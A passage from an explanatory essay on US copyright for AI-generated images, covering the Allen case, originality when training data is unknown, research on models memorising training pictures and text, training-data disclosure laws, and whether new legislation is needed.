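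The Colorado judge, William Martínez, has to interpret the Copyright Act independently, but the government wants him to defer to the Office on how the law applies to Allen's picture. He could also rule for the Office without saying how much prompting is enough. Allen argues in his motion that "at least some" of the work reflects his creative decisions. The government replies that the Office was entitled to ask for a disclaimer if more than a trivial part of the work does not reflect them. If Martínez accepted this, he would need to find only that Allen had not authored all of Midjourney's image, without deciding whether he had authored some of it.

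Allen filed his last brief on 27 February 2026, and his case was still undecided in late May, according to IP & Media Law Updates. By early December 2026, no decision in either case was publicly known.

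## How can originality be judged when training data is unknown, and whom should copyright encourage?

Howell's third question was how to assess originality when an AI system may have learned from "unknown pre-existing works". This question would remain open even if Allen and Sahni both won, because a person could count as the author of an AI-generated image that reproduces somebody else's picture.

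### A boathouse at dusk

Suppose a designer asks an image generator for a poster of a boathouse at dusk. She repaints the sky of one image by hand and registers the result. She doesn't know that the boathouse, the jetty and a heron stand almost exactly where they do in a photograph the developer used to train the system. Under the Copyright Office's view of prompts, she could claim only the sky, but suppose a court accepts her as the author of the whole image.

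Independent creation, the first half of the originality test, does not require a work to be new. In *Feist*, the Supreme Court gave the example of two poets who, unaware of each other, write identical poems. Both poems are original as long as the similarity is a coincidence and not the result of copying. The designer can truthfully testify that she never saw the photograph. If only her own knowledge counts, she is in the same position as the poets.

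That seems too generous to her. If the heron is there because the system learned from the photograph, the similarity is no coincidence. Courts already look beyond what a person knowingly copied. In 1976, a federal judge in New York found that George Harrison's "My Sweet Lord" infringed "He's So Fine", although he had copied it subconsciously. But Harrison had heard the earlier song, so a closer comparison may be a design firm whose employee secretly traces a photograph. The firm's ignorance would not make the tracing original.

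The designer would also struggle to blame the system for any copying. Her claim to authorship depends on treating the generator as her tool, and copying with a tool is still copying. If she argues instead that the generator arranged the scene by itself, she gives up her claim to the arrangement.

The designer's best answer would be evidence that the arrangement was her own idea, such as a dated sketch or a saved prompt that put the heron in the lower left corner. The overlap could then be a coincidence even if the photograph was in the training data. If she typed only "a boathouse at dusk", she has no such evidence. She also does not know what the system learned from, whereas an illustrator can describe which pictures she looked at before drawing.

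Her ignorance might not matter at first, because the Copyright Office does not normally compare an application with earlier works, so an examiner would probably not notice the photograph. If she registered promptly, anyone she sued would have to produce evidence against the poster's originality, probably without access to the training data. Courts can sometimes infer copying when two works are so alike that coincidence is implausible, so the defendant's best available evidence may be the photograph itself, compared with the poster.

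Creativity is a separate requirement, and the training data has little bearing on it. The arrangement in the poster may be very creative, but if it came from the photograph, the creativity was the photographer's. A plain grey square could be too simple for copyright even if no earlier picture influenced it.

Some researchers conflate originality with novelty. *Beyond Pairwise Comparisons* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) proposes a statistical test for whether a group of AI-generated works differs from a group of human ones, and assumes that a work must be "meaningfully distinct" from existing works to earn protection. This requirement is closer to the standard for patents, and the second of the two poets would fail it.

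### What section 103(a) could take away

The designer might not have copyright even in the sky she painted herself. Section 103(a) of the Copyright Act denies protection to "any part of the work" that uses earlier copyrighted material unlawfully. This rule would affect her only if the photograph was still in copyright and the poster took protected expression from it, not just the idea of a boathouse at dusk. A licence or a successful fair use defence would make the use lawful. Infringement in US law does not require intent, so her ignorance would not excuse her, although innocence can reduce the damages.

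How much she would lose depends on how much of the poster the photographer's arrangement affects. According to the House report on the 1976 Act, an unauthorised translation of a novel gets no copyright at all, but the owner of a poetry anthology can still sue someone who copies all of it, even if one poem was included without permission. The poster looks more like the translation, since the arrangement affects nearly everything in it.

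She could argue that the sky is a separate part. But in 1989, a federal court in California denied protection to a writer's entire unauthorised outline for a fourth *Rocky* film, including his new material, because the existing characters appeared throughout. If a court treated the poster the same way, she would also lose protection for the sky, which the Copyright Office would otherwise have let her register. Anyone she sued, not just the photographer, could raise this defence. Like independent creation, it would depend on whether the system took the arrangement from the photograph, which is unknown.

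### How often models reproduce training pictures

The closest evidence to the designer's case comes from *Reconstructing Template-Memorized Images from Natural Prompts* (Yarkoni, Sharif and Livni, 2025), which tested whether ordinary requests could reproduce training pictures by accident. The researchers collected 108 product phrases from online shops, such as "unisex t-shirt", added simple descriptions such as "floral" or "blue", and generated 11,400 images with Stable Diffusion 1.4, an image generator released in 2022. Forty-three of the phrases reproduced at least one template, a product picture that shops reuse with different designs placed on it. The researchers identified 67 templates in total, and some outputs showed real people who had modelled for the shops.

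Yarkoni and colleagues chose phrases that they expected to cause copying, so the 40% figure does not apply to prompts in general. They also searched two collections of real users' prompts and found the phrases in about one in 560 Midjourney prompts and one in 2,200 Stable Diffusion prompts. When they tried 35 short examples, 15 reproduced a template. Accidental copying therefore does happen, but the shop pictures probably appeared in the training data many times. A photograph that appeared only once would be much less likely to be reproduced.

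Newer generators seem to copy less. Yarkoni and colleagues got weaker results from Stable Diffusion 3.5, Flux-Schnell and Midjourney 6.1, although some outputs kept recognisable fragments, such as a person's pose. *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026) reports that exact copies are much rarer in newer models whose developers removed duplicates from the training data.

The amount of training data also affects how often a model produces near-copies. In *The Null Is the Hard Part*, Majhi and Bagchi (2026) trained small image models on different numbers of pictures and generated 500 images with each. A model trained on 200 pictures produced 401 near-copies. Models given the same amount of training on 1,000 pictures produced between two and six, and a model trained on 50,000 produced none. Commercial generators are far larger and learn from many more pictures, so these numbers do not directly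 apply to them.

Mukherjee and Chang found no copying. They took 2,500 images from each of two older generators, Stable Diffusion and Latent Diffusion, and compared each image with its closest match among 2,500 human artworks. They flagged an image if, on at least one measure, it was more similar to its match than 99% of the human works were to theirs. Seven images were flagged, but on inspection all seven showed different subjects from the paintings they had matched. The artworks were a stand-in for training data that the researchers did not have. Stable Diffusion was trained on billions of pictures, so the comparison would have missed nearly any copy of a particular photograph. The study is decent evidence that these generators do not mainly copy individual paintings in famous styles, but weak evidence about the designer's poster.

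Research on text shows that averages are a poor guide to any single work, so they would be little help to a novelist accused of copying. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 language models on 200 books. They gave each model short passages and calculated how likely it was to continue them word for word. Most models had not memorised most of the books, but Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce nearly all of the first *Harry Potter* novel from its opening words.

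### Testing one picture

Researchers' rough standard is that a text match of about 37 words in a row is too long to be a coincidence, according to Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*. Shorter matches can be common phrases or repeat words from the prompt. This standard applies to scientific evidence of memorisation and is not a legal test of copying.

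A similar cut-off is harder to set for pictures. Yarkoni and colleagues found that an automated check often missed copying that was obvious to people, especially when only the background or layout matched. False alarms are also common. Majhi and Bagchi tried a simple method that ranks each picture's similarity score against those of random pictures, and it wrongly flagged 596 of 2,365 pictures that the model had not memorised.

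Their better method compares a suspect picture with carefully matched ones. It confirmed 36 of 61 pictures that Stable Diffusion was already known to reproduce, while keeping the expected share of false alarms among confirmed pictures to 5%. That guarantee applies to the confirmed pictures as a group, not to any one of them, but a judge would have to decide about one poster.

An expert could also run the designer's prompt many times. If the heron kept appearing in the same spot, the system had probably memorised the photograph or others like it. If it did not, that would help the designer only slightly, because Yarkoni and colleagues saw some training pictures reproduced only once. The expert would need the version of the generator that the designer had used, which the company might have withdrawn.

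On this evidence, a court should not presume that an AI-generated image copies an earlier work. But once someone has shown that the image closely matches a particular picture, the designer's word that she had never seen that picture should not be enough to establish independent creation.

### What disclosure rules would reveal

Two recent laws make developers publish some information about training data. One is the EU's AI Act, which since August 2025 has required companies that release new general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of the content they trained on. Companies with older models have until August 2027. The European Commission's template covers the main datasets and, for material collected from the web, the top 10% of domains by volume, with a lower requirement for small companies. A court could learn from such a summary that a developer had collected material from the website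 where the photographer posted the boathouse photograph, but not whether the developer had collected that photograph. A small website might not be listed.

California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of their datasets, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the approximate number of items, and whether any of the material is under copyright. Most image generators were probably trained on some copyrighted material, so disclosing that would not help anyone decide whether a particular poster copied a particular photograph.

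Neither law requires a list of individual works. A litigant can ask the court to order a search of the training data, but Mukherjee and Chang note that access is often unavailable or disputed. If the designer were suing someone who had copied her poster, the developer might not be a party to the case.

If a thorough search found no trace of the photograph, that would help the designer a great deal. Finding it would show only that the system could have copied it. Yarkoni and colleagues describe outputs that combine details from two or three sources, such as a tattoo from one photograph and hair from another. They suspect that other outputs blend too many sources for anyone to trace.

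### The senators' letter

For her fourth question, on incentives, Howell cited a letter dated 27 October 2022 from Senators Thom Tillis and Chris Coons to the heads of the Copyright Office and the Patent and Trademark Office. The senators agreed with the agencies that existing law did not protect AI-generated inventions, but they wanted to know what the law should be in future.

They asked the agencies to set up a national commission on AI by October 2023, with members from government, universities, industry and advocacy groups. The commission would report to Congress by the end of 2024 on possible changes to the law, including new rights for AI-generated material.

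The commission appears never to have been created. According to a letter to Congress from the U.S. Copyright Office (2024), the agencies replied in December 2022 and the Office started its own study the following March. The study covered much of what the senators had asked about, and the Office also brought in economists to propose a research agenda. But a commission might have been more independent, because the Office was studying the human authorship requirement while defending it in court against Thaler.

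### Incentives for machines and for people

Howell's remark that non-human actors need no incentive is true of Thaler's machine, but it does not address his argument about the people who build and use such machines. She probably did not think it settled the question of incentives for human artists either, since she listed incentives among the open questions three pages later.

On appeal, Millett answered Thaler more directly, writing that people like him still have a reason to create because they can seek exclusive rights in works they make with AI's assistance. She added that if the human authorship requirement reduced creative work, that would be for Congress to address. She also acknowledged that machines might one day respond to economic incentives, and gave the android Data from *Star Trek* as an example of a machine far beyond current AI.

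Her answer about people depends on how much protection they can get. It works well for someone who uses AI to retouch their own drawing, but less well for Allen if the Office is right about his prompts. How much copyright encourages people to use AI therefore depends partly on Howell's first question, about how much human input authorship requires.

### Is new legislation needed?

The U.S. Copyright Office's 2025 report concluded that copyright in AI outputs was not needed to encourage AI development. Developers already have patents, trade secrets, copyright in their software and the advantage of being first to market. Hugging Face, an AI company, told the Office that the hope of copyright in outputs drives "very little to no innovation" in generative AI. Some law professors argued that users need little encouragement either, since AI makes new works so cheap to produce.

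The Office also feared that more AI-generated material would crowd out human authors. It cited an estimate by Universal Music Group that 170 million AI-generated tracks were threatening to dilute musicians' royalties. The Office considered people who use AI to carry out their own creative work to be protected already. It had registered a recording by the country singer Randy Travis, whose speech is limited after a stroke. Another singer performed the song, and an AI model converted the performance into Travis's voice.

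The best case for legislation concerns users rather than developers. Microsoft and GitHub told the Office that uncertainty about protection undermines the commercial value of works made with AI tools. A game studio that generates thousands of background images may not know which ones it can stop a rival from copying. Making such works can also be expensive, because people may spend weeks testing and choosing among outputs.

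The Office's point about crowding out is also weaker than it looks. The flood of AI music came even though purely AI-generated tracks had no copyright protection, so refusing protection evidently does not prevent it. One commenter argued that American artists would have to compete with cheap foreign AI material regardless of US law. Protection could still make the flood worse by adding another way to profit from it.

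Congress would not have to grant full copyright. Some commenters proposed a separate right with its own rules, perhaps with a shorter term. Britain has protected computer-generated works with no human author since 1988. The rights last 50 years and belong to whoever made the arrangements necessary to create the work. But after a consultation that began in 2021, the British government could not tell whether removing this protection would promote or discourage innovation.

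The Office seems correct that supporters of a new right had not shown a need for it. Its argument that legislation could do little to clarify the law is less convincing. Deciding what a person contributed to a work will always depend on the facts, but Congress could decide who owns the output when nobody contributed enough. Thaler's lawyer Abbott suggested one such rule, a presumption that the owner of an AI system is the author of its output. That rule would be clear, but it could give a company like Midjourney the rights to its users' pictures, which would do little to encourage the artists Howell had in mind.
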